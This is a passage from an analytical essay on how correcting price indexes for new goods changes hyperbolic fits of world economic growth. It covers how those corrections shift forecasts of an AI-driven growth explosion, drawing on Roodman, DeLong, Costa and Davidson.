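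To see where the pattern comes from, Roodman refitted the model repeatedly, using only the data before each date. When he fitted it to data up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years, actual GWP in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. GWP in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though those fits included the high 1820 value. If the model were right, any three given dates in a row would all be above the 90th percentile about once in a thousand times. Recent growth, by contrast, is slower than the model predicts. The low observations are those since 1960 in the paper and the four since 1990 in Roodman's essay.

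Starting from GWP in 2010, the preferred estimates give a median of about $94 trillion for 2019, but the actual figure was $74 trillion. The model's random term is large enough that chance could explain this gap. The evidence against the model is that output has repeatedly been lower than it predicts.

Roodman didn't report this check for DeLong's figures, but the shortcut from the previous comparison gives some idea of the result. It calculates the growth the fitted law implies at the output levels the economy actually reached. The table uses a B of 0.517 for the preferred column and assumes 0.595 for the ex-Nordhaus column.

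| Growth in output | Ex-Nordhaus, actual | Ex-Nordhaus, fitted | Preferred, actual | Preferred, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1900 | 3.2-fold | 2.0-fold | 6.3-fold | 2.2-fold |
| 1980–2000 | 1.9-fold | 2.7-fold | 2.2-fold | 3.9-fold |

By this estimate, a correction that begins in 1800 worsens the misfit in both periods. The effect is largest in the nineteenth century, because the correction doubles growth then while the fitted law barely changes. The recent shortfall also widens, even though the correction raises actual growth since 1980. The fitted law has to be steeper to match fast growth in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, so it implies even faster growth at today's output. The ex-Nordhaus column may have a B below 0.595, which would make its recent gap smaller than in the table and its contrast with the preferred column larger. A full refit would probably also enlarge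 the random term to cover the extra variation, so the percentiles might look less extreme than these ratios.

Roodman keeps the hyperbola despite the misfit. He points out that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, and that nobody can yet tell whether the present one is permanent or a pause of a century or so. One reader of the essay replied that the slowdown doesn't need to be treated as a possible pause. In that reader's view, it was already well known that more people produce more innovation, which speeds up growth, and that this law stopped holding for population once families no longer had more children as they got richer. The reader thought that models of early growth normally stop working at some point, and that the new statistics are a useful technical repair but give little evidence about whether an explosion is coming.

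## Corrections that start earlier or change over time

DeLong's correction adds 0.69 percentage points to annual growth from 1800 to 2000 and nothing before 1800. But Europeans bought printed books, tobacco and tea before 1800, and the gains since then may not have come at a steady rate. Changing either assumption alters the fitted growth curve, even if the total gain stays fourfold.

### New goods before 1800

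The record for lighting is long enough to compare progress before and after 1800. In a passage quoted by AIER, an American economic research institute, Nordhaus calculates that lighting efficiency rose 0.04% a year from Babylonian lamps to the candles of the early nineteenth century. Between 1800 and 1992 it rose 3.5% a year, a 900-fold gain over the period.

The quoted earlier rate of 0.04% a year may be too high. In the Human Progress figures, a spermaceti candle is about 1.7 times as efficient as a sesame-oil lamp. If about 3,500 years separate the two, efficiency improved by only 0.015% a year. The early town gas lamp, about four times as efficient as the oil lamp, fits the quoted rate much better.

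Even if lighting improved by 0.04% a year before 1800, it improved almost ninety times as fast afterward. If new goods in general followed the same pattern, DeLong's correction of 0.69 points a year after 1800 would imply a correction of about 0.008 points before. That would raise his growth rate for the first millennium from 0.065% to 0.073% a year. In a radio interview published by WFDD, Nordhaus describes the gains in lighting before 1800 as very modest and the change of pace around then as enormous.

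Other goods improved sooner. Axios' *Gutenberg's legacy and populism* (2019) reports Dittmar and Seabold's finding that book prices fell by 1.7% a year for more than a century after Gutenberg, or more than 80% over a hundred years. But books were a small share of most people's spending. If a good accounts for 1% of spending, a 1.7% yearly fall in its price adds about 0.017 percentage points to annual real income growth.

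In *Sweet Diversity*, Hersh and Voth estimate what tea, coffee and sugar were worth to English consumers between 1600 and 1800. Wage indexes for the period rely mostly on the prices of bread, wheat and beer, and show no lasting improvement. The real price of sugar fell from over 32 pence a pound in 1600 to 8.3 pence in 1800, and that of tea fell by 91% between 1690 and 1800. The three goods became a much larger part of household budgets, reaching 8.7% of spending by 1801.

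Hersh and Voth's first method estimates the gain from how much people cut their purchases when the price rises. If a 1% price increase reduces purchases by only 0.4%, buyers would have paid far more than they did, so the gain is large. As a share of spending, the gain is roughly half the budget share divided by that response, or 0.5 × 8.7% / 0.4, which is about 11%. Across different estimates of the response, they mostly get 10% to 14%. Their second method fits a model of demand to the whole history of falling prices and rising purchases, and gives 7% to 9%.

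They conclude that the three goods made English consumers better off by about a tenth. For the gain to be 3% or less, a 1% price increase would have had to cut purchases by at least 1.43%, far more than any of their estimates. Smuggling is a bigger worry for the second method, because import statistics miss smuggled tea, and legal imports may have risen faster than actual consumption as duties fell.

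The formula behind DeLong's factor of four gives nearly the same answer. If 91.3% of spending still goes to old goods and the elasticity of substitution is 2, the gain is a factor of 1/0.913, or 9.5%. The match is partly luck, because an elasticity of 2 means buyers respond to prices several times more strongly than Hersh and Voth found.

A 10% gain over two centuries adds only 0.05 percentage points a year to growth. Tomatoes, chocolate and tobacco would add something, and potatoes more, but the uncorrected output figures already include part of the gain from potatoes. Nunn and Qian found that potatoes increased the Old World's population and urbanization, and extra people count towards world output. Tea and sugar had no such effect on population, according to Hersh and Voth, so the uncorrected figures miss their benefits.

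A gain measured for England also does not apply to the whole world. Hersh and Voth attribute the cheaper supply of these goods partly to the growing exploitation of slave labour on Caribbean plantations, and they count only the benefit to English buyers.

### Spreading the fourfold gain over more centuries

DeLong's fourfold gain could be right in total but start too late. The table shows the effect of spreading the gain evenly from different starting dates to 2000 and adding the extra growth to his ex-Nordhaus column. The third column compares growth in 1800–1850 with growth in 1500–1800. The last two columns give explosion dates from the two-point method, with 1950–2000 as the later period.

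| Correction starts in | Extra growth a year | Rise in growth at 1800 | Date, compared with 1800–1850 | Date, compared with 1–1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0 | 2.1-fold | 2020 | 2006 |
| 1800 | 0.69 points | 3.9-fold | 2048 | 2007 |
| 1500 | 0.28 points | 1.6-fold | 2031 | 2011 |
| 1000 | 0.14 points | 1.8-fold | 2025 | 2013 |
| 1 | 0.07 points | 1.9-fold | 2023 | 2020 |

With any of the earlier starts, growth rises less at 1800 than without a correction, because the correction adds growth both before and after that year. An earlier start brings the explosion date nearer when the comparison begins in 1800–1850, because less of the correction falls in the slow early decades of industry. But it delays the explosion date when the comparison begins in the first millennium, because it reduces the extra growth at the end of the data.

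The two comparisons disagree by 41 years if the correction starts in 1800, but by only three years if it starts in the year 1. Spreading a small amount of extra growth over two thousand years therefore makes the result depend less on the choice of sample, but it does not make the history more explosive.

Spreading the gain also creates a new jump in growth at the new starting date. If the correction starts in 1500, the growth rate rises more than sixfold from 1000–1500 to 1500–1800, compared with 3.6-fold without a correction. This jump is smaller than DeLong's in percentage points but larger in proportion, because growth before 1500 was so slow. A correction that built up gradually would avoid the jump, as Roodman's e^(−h) adjustment did when he used it to lower early output.

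The evidence on early modern goods doesn't support moving much of the gain before 1800. Suppose an earlier gain is added to the fourfold gain since 1800, so that growth rises at 1800 by the same proportion as in the uncorrected figures. New goods would then have had to make people about 2.7 times better off between 1500 and 1800. Hersh and Voth's figure for England is about 1.1. Applying even that to the whole world would move the explosion date, compared with the first millennium, by about half a year.

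### Bias in the American price index since 1888

The bias in a price index is the amount by which it overstates inflation each year. *Estimating Real Income in the United States from 1888 to 1994* (Costa, 2001) estimated the bias in the US Consumer Price Index (CPI) from what families spent on food.

The method uses Engel's law, which says that families spend a smaller share of their budget on food as they become richer. Suppose two families, one in 1919 and one in 1935, have the same number of children and the same spending after adjusting for official inflation. If the share spent on food is smaller in 1935, and changes in the relative price of food don't explain the difference, the later family is probably richer than the official figures suggest.

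Costa compared surveys from 1917–19 and 1935–36. Among families with the same measured means, the share spent on food at home was 1.6 percentage points smaller in the later survey. Within the surveys, a family with 1% more to spend had a food share about 0.13 points smaller. Dividing 1.6 by 0.13 suggests that the later families were about 12% better off than measured, so the price index had overstated inflation by around 0.7% a year.

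| Period | Estimated bias a year | Range across methods |
|---|---|---|
| 1888–1919 | −0.1% | −0.1% to 0.3% |
| 1919–1935 | 0.7% | 0.4% to 1.1% |
| 1960–1972 | 0.4% | −0.2% to 0.4% |
| 1972–1982 | 2.7% | 1.9% to 3.9% |
| 1982–1994 | 0.6% | 0.1% to 1.6% |

The surveys before and after the Second World War were too different to combine, so there is no estimate for 1935–1960. The working paper, *American Living Standards, 1888-1994* (Costa 2000), estimated the bias at 0.3% for the 1960s and placed the high bias in 1973–1982. A rougher calculation in the paper gave a low bias for the 1950s.

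Weighted by the length of each period, the estimates average about 0.6% a year, close to DeLong's 0.69%. But more than half of the total bias comes from the ten years after 1972, and new goods probably weren't the main cause. The index then counted housing costs twice by including both house prices and mortgage interest in the cost of owning a home. Costa cites a study by Dougherty and Van Order that attributes a bias of roughly 2% a year between 1972 and 1980 to this and other errors in housing costs. Subtracting that from the 2.7% estimate for those ten years leaves about 0.7% a year, about the same as in the 1920s and early 1930s.

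New goods better explain the rise in bias after 1919. Radio sales increased eightfold between 1923 and 1929, and cheap chain stores spread. Refrigerators entered the index only in 1934, when 40% of households already had a mechanical one. Rents and house prices also moved differently in these years, which affected the index in both directions.

Without the housing error, the American bias seems to have stepped up from about zero to roughly half a percentage point a year after the First World War, with no clear trend afterwards. The estimates are too imprecise to support a more detailed conclusion. The bias of −0.1% a year for 1888–1919 fits Gordon's argument that official indexes must once have understated inflation for some large categories of spending, but it is far too small to resolve his paradox about impossibly low past incomes.

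Costa's estimates also leave out improvements in the quality of existing goods, which a new-goods correction is meant to count. The method can detect the effect of goods that entered the index late, but if a better lamp costs the same as the old one and the family still spends the same share on food, the estimated bias does not change. That may be one reason the method finds almost no bias in 1888–1919, when electric light was spreading.

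*Missing Growth from Creative Destruction* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2019) uses records of American businesses to estimate how much growth the statistics missed in recent decades. When a product disappears, statisticians often assume that its price would have risen as fast as the prices of products that survived. If a better product has replaced it, this assumption misses the improvement. Customers should then move towards the newcomers, so the paper infers the missed growth from the shrinking market share of surviving businesses. The reasoning is similar to the spending-share formula behind DeLong's factor of four.

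They estimate that this error hid about half a percentage point of growth a year between 1983 and 2013, mostly in hotels and restaurants rather than manufacturing. An earlier version by Aghion and colleagues gave at least 0.6 points and attributed most of it to better products replacing old ones rather than to additional varieties. Both figures are close to Costa's 0.6% for 1982–1994, but the two methods measure different errors, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

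The trend in the bias matters more than its level for judging acceleration. Schreyer and Reinsdorf describe a claim by economists from Silicon Valley and Wall Street that official statistics overlook enough digital output to explain the productivity slowdown since the mid-2000s. For that to be true, the bias must have risen sharply. Aghion and colleagues find that the growth missing from official statistics did not accelerate much after 2005, so the error they measure can't explain the slowdown. Their method doesn't cover free digital services that people use at home, so their finding doesn't fully rule out the claim.

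Economists have also disagreed about whether the bias has grown over the longer term. The Boskin Commission, which reported to the US Senate, thought it probably had, because there were more goods, technology changed faster, and spending had shifted to services, whose quality is hard to measure. Costa points out that studies of particular goods, such as cars and light, suggest the reverse, and that statisticians have kept improving their methods.

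### The same gain on three time profiles

We can compare a steady, a rising and a falling bias in the invented economy from the section on hyperbolic growth, where the scale exponent B is 0.5 and output explodes in 2100. Measured growth is 0.67% in 1800 and 2% in 2000, and measured output rises ninefold between those years.

With a fourfold gain from new goods, corrected output rises 36-fold between 1800 and 2000 in every version, but the extra growth comes at different times. In the steady version, it is 0.69 percentage points every year. In the rising version, it increases linearly from zero in 1800 to 1.39 points in 2000, so new goods raise output by 41% in the first century and 183% in the second. In the falling version, it decreases linearly from 1.39 points to zero. The table gives B and the explosion date, calculated from the growth rates in 1800 and 2000 and the rise in output between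 them.

| Extra growth from new goods | Growth in 1800 | Growth in 2000 | B | Explosion date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67% | 2.00% | 0.50 | 2100 |
| Steady | 1.36% | 2.69% | 0.19 | 2195 |
| Rising | 0.67% | 3.39% | 0.45 | 2065 |
| Falling | 2.05% | 2.00% | just below 0 | none |

The same total gain can move the fitted explosion 35 years earlier, delay it by 95 years or remove it, depending on its timing. The falling profile raises early growth so much that growth no longer accelerates between 1800 and 2000. The rising profile brings the explosion date forward, even though it lowers B, because it raises growth in 2000 so much.

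A forecaster who used only the growth rate in 2000 and its rise that year would get different dates: 2126 for the rising profile, 2135 for the steady one and 2153 for the falling one. All three are later than 2100, even though the rising bias adds acceleration. The time left is the growth rate divided by its yearly rise, and a correction changes both. It shortens the time left only if the bias is rising by a larger percentage of its own level than measured growth is. In 2000, measured growth is rising by 1% of its own level per year, and the rising bias by only 0.5%.

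DeLong's ex-Nordhaus column gives similar results. The next table applies his fourfold gain to it with each of the three profiles.

| Extra growth from new goods | Date, compared with 1800–1850 | Date, compared with 1–1000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2020 | 2006 |
| Steady | 2048 | 2007 |
| Rising | 2020 | 2002 |
| Falling | 2105 | 2012 |

The timing of the gain moves the date by 85 years if the comparison begins in 1800–1850, and by ten years if it begins in the first millennium. Correcting for a rising bias does not change the date in the shorter comparison and brings it four years closer in the longer one.

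A later start has much the same effect as a rising bias. If the whole fourfold gain came after 1900, the date compared with 1800–1850 would be 2013. Costa's estimates for 1888–1919 give some support to a start that late, but Nordhaus's light prices don't, because they had already fallen a long way by then. For the years since 1980, neither Costa nor Aghion and colleagues find the steady increase that the rising profile requires.

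### From American bias to world output

Applying the American estimates to the whole world would be a mistake even if they were exact. New goods don't reach every country at the same time, so the bias for the world can rise while the bias for the richest country falls.

Suppose a rich country produces a quarter of world output and other countries produce the rest. A set of new goods doubles real income over forty years wherever it arrives, which adds 1.7 points a year to growth. The rich country gets the goods between 1920 and 1960, and the others get them between 1980 and 2020. A study of the rich country would find a bias that fell from 1.7 points a year to zero. For the world as a whole, the bias would be about 0.4 points in the first period and 1.3 points in the second. Applying the rich country's estimates to the world would remove acceleration when the correct adjustment would add it.

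The size of the gain can also differ. Hersh and Voth argue that a new good matters more to people who have few goods to choose from, which would make the gains larger in countries where the range of goods was still narrow. But people too poor to buy new goods gain little from them.

Some of the American bias is specific to the United States. The double counting of housing costs came from how one agency built one index, and there is no reason to expect that other countries made the same error in the same decade. The CPI covers only what households buy, while world output also includes machinery, buildings and government services.

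Costa's samples do not represent even the United States as a whole. They contain only urban married couples with a husband of working age in the labour force, and the early surveys left out the poorest families. Between 1919 and 1935 the estimated cumulative bias was 6% for white families and 57% for black families. The estimate for black families may be unreliable, because the 1935 survey included only 152 black households.

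## What the corrections do to takeoff forecasts

Correcting for new goods changes how steeply a fitted hyperbola rises and, in some samples, the date at which it goes to infinity. The correction also matters for judging how accurate the forecasts have been so far, because growth that price indexes miss could in principle explain why measured growth has fallen behind the curves.

### From a fitted curve to a takeoff date

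Roodman's median explosion year is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. He does not expect infinite output then, because in his view an infinity means that the model leaves out something that will eventually matter, such as the time people need to adopt an invention. He does conclude that if the long-run pattern continues, another economic explosion will come, most plausibly through AI. The explosion need not last, since simulated output shoots up and then collapses when he adds natural resources that production uses up.

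The conventional forecast is for much slower growth. Roodman summarises it as world growth settling at 2.5% a year or less, because population growth is slowing and the poorer countries that now grow fast will slow down as they catch up with rich ones.

The argument that AI could cause a takeoff draws on a theory of why growth accelerated in the past. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, describes a loop in which ideas raise output, output supports more people, and more people have more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, because families began to have fewer children as they grew richer. Output per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady 2% a year since about 1900. AI systems that could replace human workers in production and research would restore the loop, since extra output would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas.

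A hyperbola has no single date at which a takeoff begins, so forecasters choose a threshold. Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021) defines explosive growth as GWP growth of more than 30% a year. At 30% a year, the world economy doubles every two to three years, compared with every 20 to 30 years at about 3%, the average since 1900. On a hyperbola with B = 0.55 and an explosion in 2047, the doubling that starts in 2026 takes 6.7 years, and the next three take 4.5, 3.1 and 2.1 years. Yearly growth passes 30% in about 2040. Davidson gets a slightly later date from Roodman's full model, which includes random shocks and gives a 50% chance of 30% growth by 2043.

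The way output is measured can change the date when growth crosses a threshold without changing the explosion date. If a correction that rises as a power of output makes every growth rate 1.25 times as high, the curve still explodes in 2047, but growth passes 30% almost two years earlier. DeLong's constant correction of 0.69 points would bring the crossing forward by only two or three months, because 0.69 points is small compared with 30%.

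*Transformative AI* (TAI) is AI that would speed up world growth roughly tenfold, to 20–30% a year. *How Roodman's GWP model translates to TAI timelines* calculates dates for TAI from the model but warns against using it to predict when TAI will arrive. It suggests using the model to answer people who dismiss TAI as unprecedented or out of line with history. That argument holds whichever of DeLong's columns is used, since growth rose about elevenfold between 1500–1800 and 1950–2000 in his ex-Nordhaus figures and about thirteenfold in his preferred ones.

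### Davidson's doubts about the date

Davidson derived the 2043 forecast but does not trust it. Roodman's model predicts growth from the level of output and does not separately account for recent growth. Even with data up to 2019, its median forecast for growth in 2020 was 7%, about twice the rate of the previous two decades and more than three times the 2% rate of the leading economies.

A higher starting growth rate brings takeoff closer because hyperbolic growth accelerates slowly at first. With B at 0.55, growth takes 65 years to rise from 2% to 7%, then 18 years to rise by about the same factor, from 7% to 24%. A model that starts at 7% therefore skips the first 65 years.

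When Davidson forced the model to start from 2% growth in 2020, the median date for 30% growth moved from 2043 to 2110 or later. Starting from 3.5%, the recent world average, gave about 2075. He gives these versions more weight than the original when forecasting the next few decades, but he doesn't claim they are better, because recent growth may have been unusually slow.

Starting from actual growth also shows how much a new-goods correction changes the forecast today. With measured growth of 3.1% and a B of 0.55, the explosion is 59 years away, in 2085. Adding DeLong's 0.69 points to growth and keeping B the same brings it forward to 2074. But a forecaster who corrects recent growth has to correct the history as well, which lowered B by about 0.07 in samples that start in 10,000 BCE. With B at 0.48, the date is 2081. The full correction therefore brings the explosion forward by about four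 years, while changing the starting growth rate moves it by decades.

Davidson's other objection is that Roodman's model attributes growth to a feedback loop in which more output leads to more people, which has not happened for about 140 years. The model may describe growth well again once AI systems can do the work of people, but it can't be used to predict when that will be, because it assumes that the loop is already running.

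For the period since 1900, Davidson prefers models in which each advance takes more research effort than the last, so steady growth requires a steadily growing number of researchers. He writes that these models predict slower growth in output per person as population growth slows, so he considers stagnation highly plausible and explosive growth by 2100 plausible but far from certain. He also reports a survey in which every expert thought it at least 90% likely that growth in output per person would average below 5% a year until 2100. The experts were shown figures for the twentieth century only and were not asked about outcomes they considered less than 10% likely.

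The steady 2% growth measured in the leading economies depends on price indexes. Correcting for a constant bias in those indexes would give a higher but still steady rate. Costa's estimates for the United States suggest that the bias rose once, after the First World War, so corrected growth would rise by about half a point at that time and then stay level. Neither pattern looks like the start of a climb towards 30% growth.

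### Smooth acceleration or a few jumps

The researcher Ben Garfinkel questions whether growth followed a smooth curve at all. His *Does economic history point toward a singularity* finds very little support for the claim that growth rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century. As far as he can tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Most of the newer archaeological series he looked at show no clear hyperbolic pattern, and the best-founded ones fit it slightly badly.

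Garfinkel accepts that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. He argues that a one-off transition explains this at least as well as hyperbolic growth over thousands of years, and gives less reason to expect another transition. His case is a useful check on bolder claims, such as the one in Slate Star Codex's *1960* that economic history follows a near-perfect straight line towards the early twenty-first century, which a Roman economist could have drawn from the data of his time. We can't tell where that line would have pointed without knowing the growth rate of the Roman era.

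In his reply, Paul Christiano, who had commented on Garfinkel's draft, agrees that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are very noisy, and that a 1.5-fold error in the population of the year 1 would be enough to distort them. Dropping them removes one piece of evidence for smooth acceleration, but also one of the main pieces against it, so he thinks people should mostly return to the view they started with. His own starting view favours the smooth curve. A history made of three separate exponentials needs more parameters, and he thinks it fits badly after 1500, where the data are most reliable.

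DeLong's columns give different answers on that last point. The table shows how much growth rose from each period to the next.

| Change in period | Ex-Nordhaus | Preferred |
|---|---|---|
| 1500–1800 to 1800–1850 | 2.1-fold | 3.9-fold |
| 1800–1850 to 1850–1900 | 2.1-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 1850–1900 to 1900–1950 | 1.2-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 1900–1950 to 1950–2000 | 2.0-fold | 1.8-fold |

Without the correction, growth roughly doubles in three of the four steps, which looks like Christiano's continuous acceleration. With it, there is one big jump around 1800 and a gentler rise afterwards, which is closer to Garfinkel's transition. But the correction is weak evidence for a jump at best, because the jump comes from DeLong's choice of 1800 as the starting date, which the evidence on particular goods supports only in part. The correction also leaves growth before 1800 unchanged, so it does not bear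 on the period Garfinkel and Christiano disagree about most.

A history of jumps would not rule out a takeoff either. Roodman, in his comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, finds it plausible that growth accelerates in episodes and that they are all over. But Hanson's episodes would also lead to an explosion if they continued, and Roodman knows of no simple theory for why growth would come in episodes. Forecasts based on jumps are also more sensitive to the correction than forecasts based on long hyperbolas, since dropping it delayed the projected date of Hanson's next growth mode by about 32 years. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth, which seems fair for either column.

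### Fitted dates that have already passed

Two curves fitted to DeLong's figures put the explosion of world output at dates that have now passed. Hanson's best-fitting hyperbola for the preferred series becomes infinite in 2004. Roodman's fit, almost certainly to the corrected figures, has a median explosion date of 2022.

The International Monetary Fund's (IMF's) *Statistical Appendix* (2026) puts actual world growth at an average of 3.3% a year for 2008–2017 and at 3.8% for 2022. The fastest recent year was 2021, at 6.7%, but output had fallen by 2.7% in the pandemic year of 2020, and growth over the two years averaged 1.9%. The IMF's October figures, reported in the Associated Press' *IMF Raises its Forecast for World Growth this Year* (2026), are 3.5% for 2025, 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027.

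Half of the simulated histories explode after the median date, so growth rates test the fit better than that date does. A curve with Roodman's B of 0.517 and 22 years left before the explosion implies growth of about 8.8% in 2000. DeLong's preferred column shows 4.0% a year for 1975–2000, so growth in the corrected fit was already far above growth in the corrected data when the data ended.

The predicted date of the explosion also moves later as newer data are added. Roodman's own series gave a median date of 2031 with data up to 2000, and 2047 with data up to 2019. On the IMF's figures, output grew by another 23% between 2019 and 2026. Putting that output into the 2019 fit, with its parameters unchanged, moves the date back about another four years, to 2051.

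| Output known up to | Median explosion date | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 2031 | 31 |
| 2019 | 2047 | 28 |
| 2026 | about 2051 | 25 |

Over 26 years, the predicted growth explosion has come only about six years nearer. Davidson likewise objects that anyone who used the model to predict explosive growth soon would have been wrong repeatedly in recent decades.

### Could the acceleration have gone unmeasured?

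Perhaps growth did accelerate, but the price indexes failed to capture it. A reader raised a version of this idea with Davidson, asking what an iPhone would have cost in 2000 and whether a better estimate would bring recent growth back into line with Roodman's model.

The missing growth is easy to calculate for a hyperbola with B = 0.55 that explodes in 2047, because its growth rate is 1/(0.55 × the number of years left until 2047).

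| Year | Growth on the curve | Measured growth | Growth that must be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 6.5% | 3.0% | 3.5 points |
| 2022 | 7.3% | 3.8% | 3.5 points |
| 2026 | 8.7% | 3.1% | 5.6 points |
| 2031 | 11.4% | 3.1% (April forecast) | 8.3 points |

Growth was unusually low in 2019. Measured growth averaged about 3.6% a year between 2000 and 2019, and the gap in 2019 is still 2.9 points when compared with that average.

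Every published estimate of the bias is much smaller than the gap in 2026. DeLong's correction adds 0.69 points a year, and the American estimates for the decades since the early 1980s are slightly lower. Nordhaus's high case requires 1.4 points, a quarter of the gap. Even Costa's 2.7 points for 1972–1982, most of which is a housing error, is less than half of the gap.

At the IMF's purchasing-power prices, 5.6% of world output in 2026 is about $12.5 trillion, or $1,500 per person. New goods would have had to bring that much unrecorded benefit in one year, on top of all the unrecorded benefit of earlier years. Davidson's impression is that the amounts people tell economists they would pay to keep free services such as email and social media are too small to change GDP growth much.

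He also told the reader that statisticians missed new goods in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries too, so a correction may not raise recent growth relative to earlier growth, as it would have to do to bring the data closer to the model. In Roodman's fits to data ending in 2000, switching to DeLong's corrected figures widened the recent shortfall in growth from roughly two percentage points to nearly five.

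The 2047 curve would therefore hold only if the missing growth were recent, worldwide and rising quickly. Aghion and colleagues found little evidence of such a rise in American data. A rise elsewhere is possible, but it would have to be enormous to shift the world total.

Missing growth, even if it exists, may also not matter for the theory. In Roodman's model, output speeds up growth only through reinvestment. Someone who enjoys a free video service benefits, but that benefit can't be reinvested. Better research software can speed up later discoveries, and statisticians may undervalue that too. A correction for new consumer goods mixes the two kinds of gain. If most of the correction is enjoyment that nobody can reinvest, the uncorrected series is better for forecasting a takeoff, although the corrected series better measures how well people live.

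### Would official statistics register a takeoff?

The same problem could hide a future takeoff, depending on what form it took. A takeoff that produced more of the goods people already buy would be easy to see. If robots built twice as many houses and power stations, statisticians would count them at existing prices and real GDP would rise accordingly. Part of the theory of AI-driven growth describes this kind of takeoff, in which machines produce output that is invested in more machines.

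So far AI has affected measured growth mainly through spending on data centres and chips. Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026) reports the IMF's view that AI investment has offset much of the damage from the war in the Middle East, though imports offset the boost in the United States, where they make up a large share of that investment. GDP subtracts imports, so an American data centre full of imported chips adds less to American GDP than it cost. GWP counts the chips once, because every import is another country's export. A takeoff in investment would therefore appear in GWP even if it raised GDP only modestly in the country doing the spending.

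Measured GDP should also include at least part of AI's effect on ordinary production. Suppose a clothing company replaces $100 of design work with an AI service that costs $5. Statisticians can detect the gain without pricing the AI service correctly. If the company passes on the saving, the price of a shirt falls, and shirts are already in the price index. If it doesn't, its profits rise, and GDP includes profits.

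Household purchases are harder to measure, because a price index misses the gain when people switch to something new. The formula behind DeLong's factor of four implies that, with an elasticity of substitution of 2, new goods that take 23% of spending in a year make people 30% better off that year. The official figures could then miss growth at Davidson's threshold. With an elasticity of 3, new goods would need to take 41% of spending to produce the same gain.

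A shift that large would also take a quarter of sales from shops and producers of older goods within a year, and the market-share method that Aghion and colleagues used would detect it. Costa's method offers another test, based on the share of spending that goes on food. On her estimates, a 30% rise in real income would cut that share by about 3.4 percentage points in a year, compared with 0.4 points for ordinary growth of 3%. This test would work less well if people got the new goods free, or spent the same share on food despite being better off.

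Even when statisticians track a new service perfectly, its effect on GDP depends on how much people spend on it. In Christiano's example, an automated part of the economy doubles every one to two years and adds about five percentage points to growth once it makes up a tenth of the total. By the same arithmetic, if a sector's real output doubles every year and the rest of the economy grows at 3%, the sector needs about 35% of spending to bring total growth to 30%. A service that becomes very cheap may never reach that share, however much people use it.

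How much these problems matter depends on the size of AI's effect on growth, and economists disagree widely about that. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) contrasts Daron Acemoglu's view that AI will add less than 2% to American GDP over ten years with predictions of world growth above 30% a year. Potlogea and Ho's own model of AI automation, GATE, produces growth surges more easily than they had expected. Acemoglu's figure is below 0.2% a year, less than half of the bias that Aghion and colleagues found. If new AI goods made the bias only slightly larger, an effect of that size might not appear in official statistics at all. Growth of 30% would be harder to miss, unless nearly all of it came as new or free goods for households.

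The definition of output might also change. Roodman suggests that if AI systems do the economic accounting a century from now, they may include the welfare of artificial minds in GWP. Those minds would probably far outnumber people, so adding them would revise the series by much more than DeLong's factor of four. Growth in GWP would then depend partly on the date the accountants chose to start counting them, just as DeLong's growth rate at 1800 depends on the date he chose for new goods.
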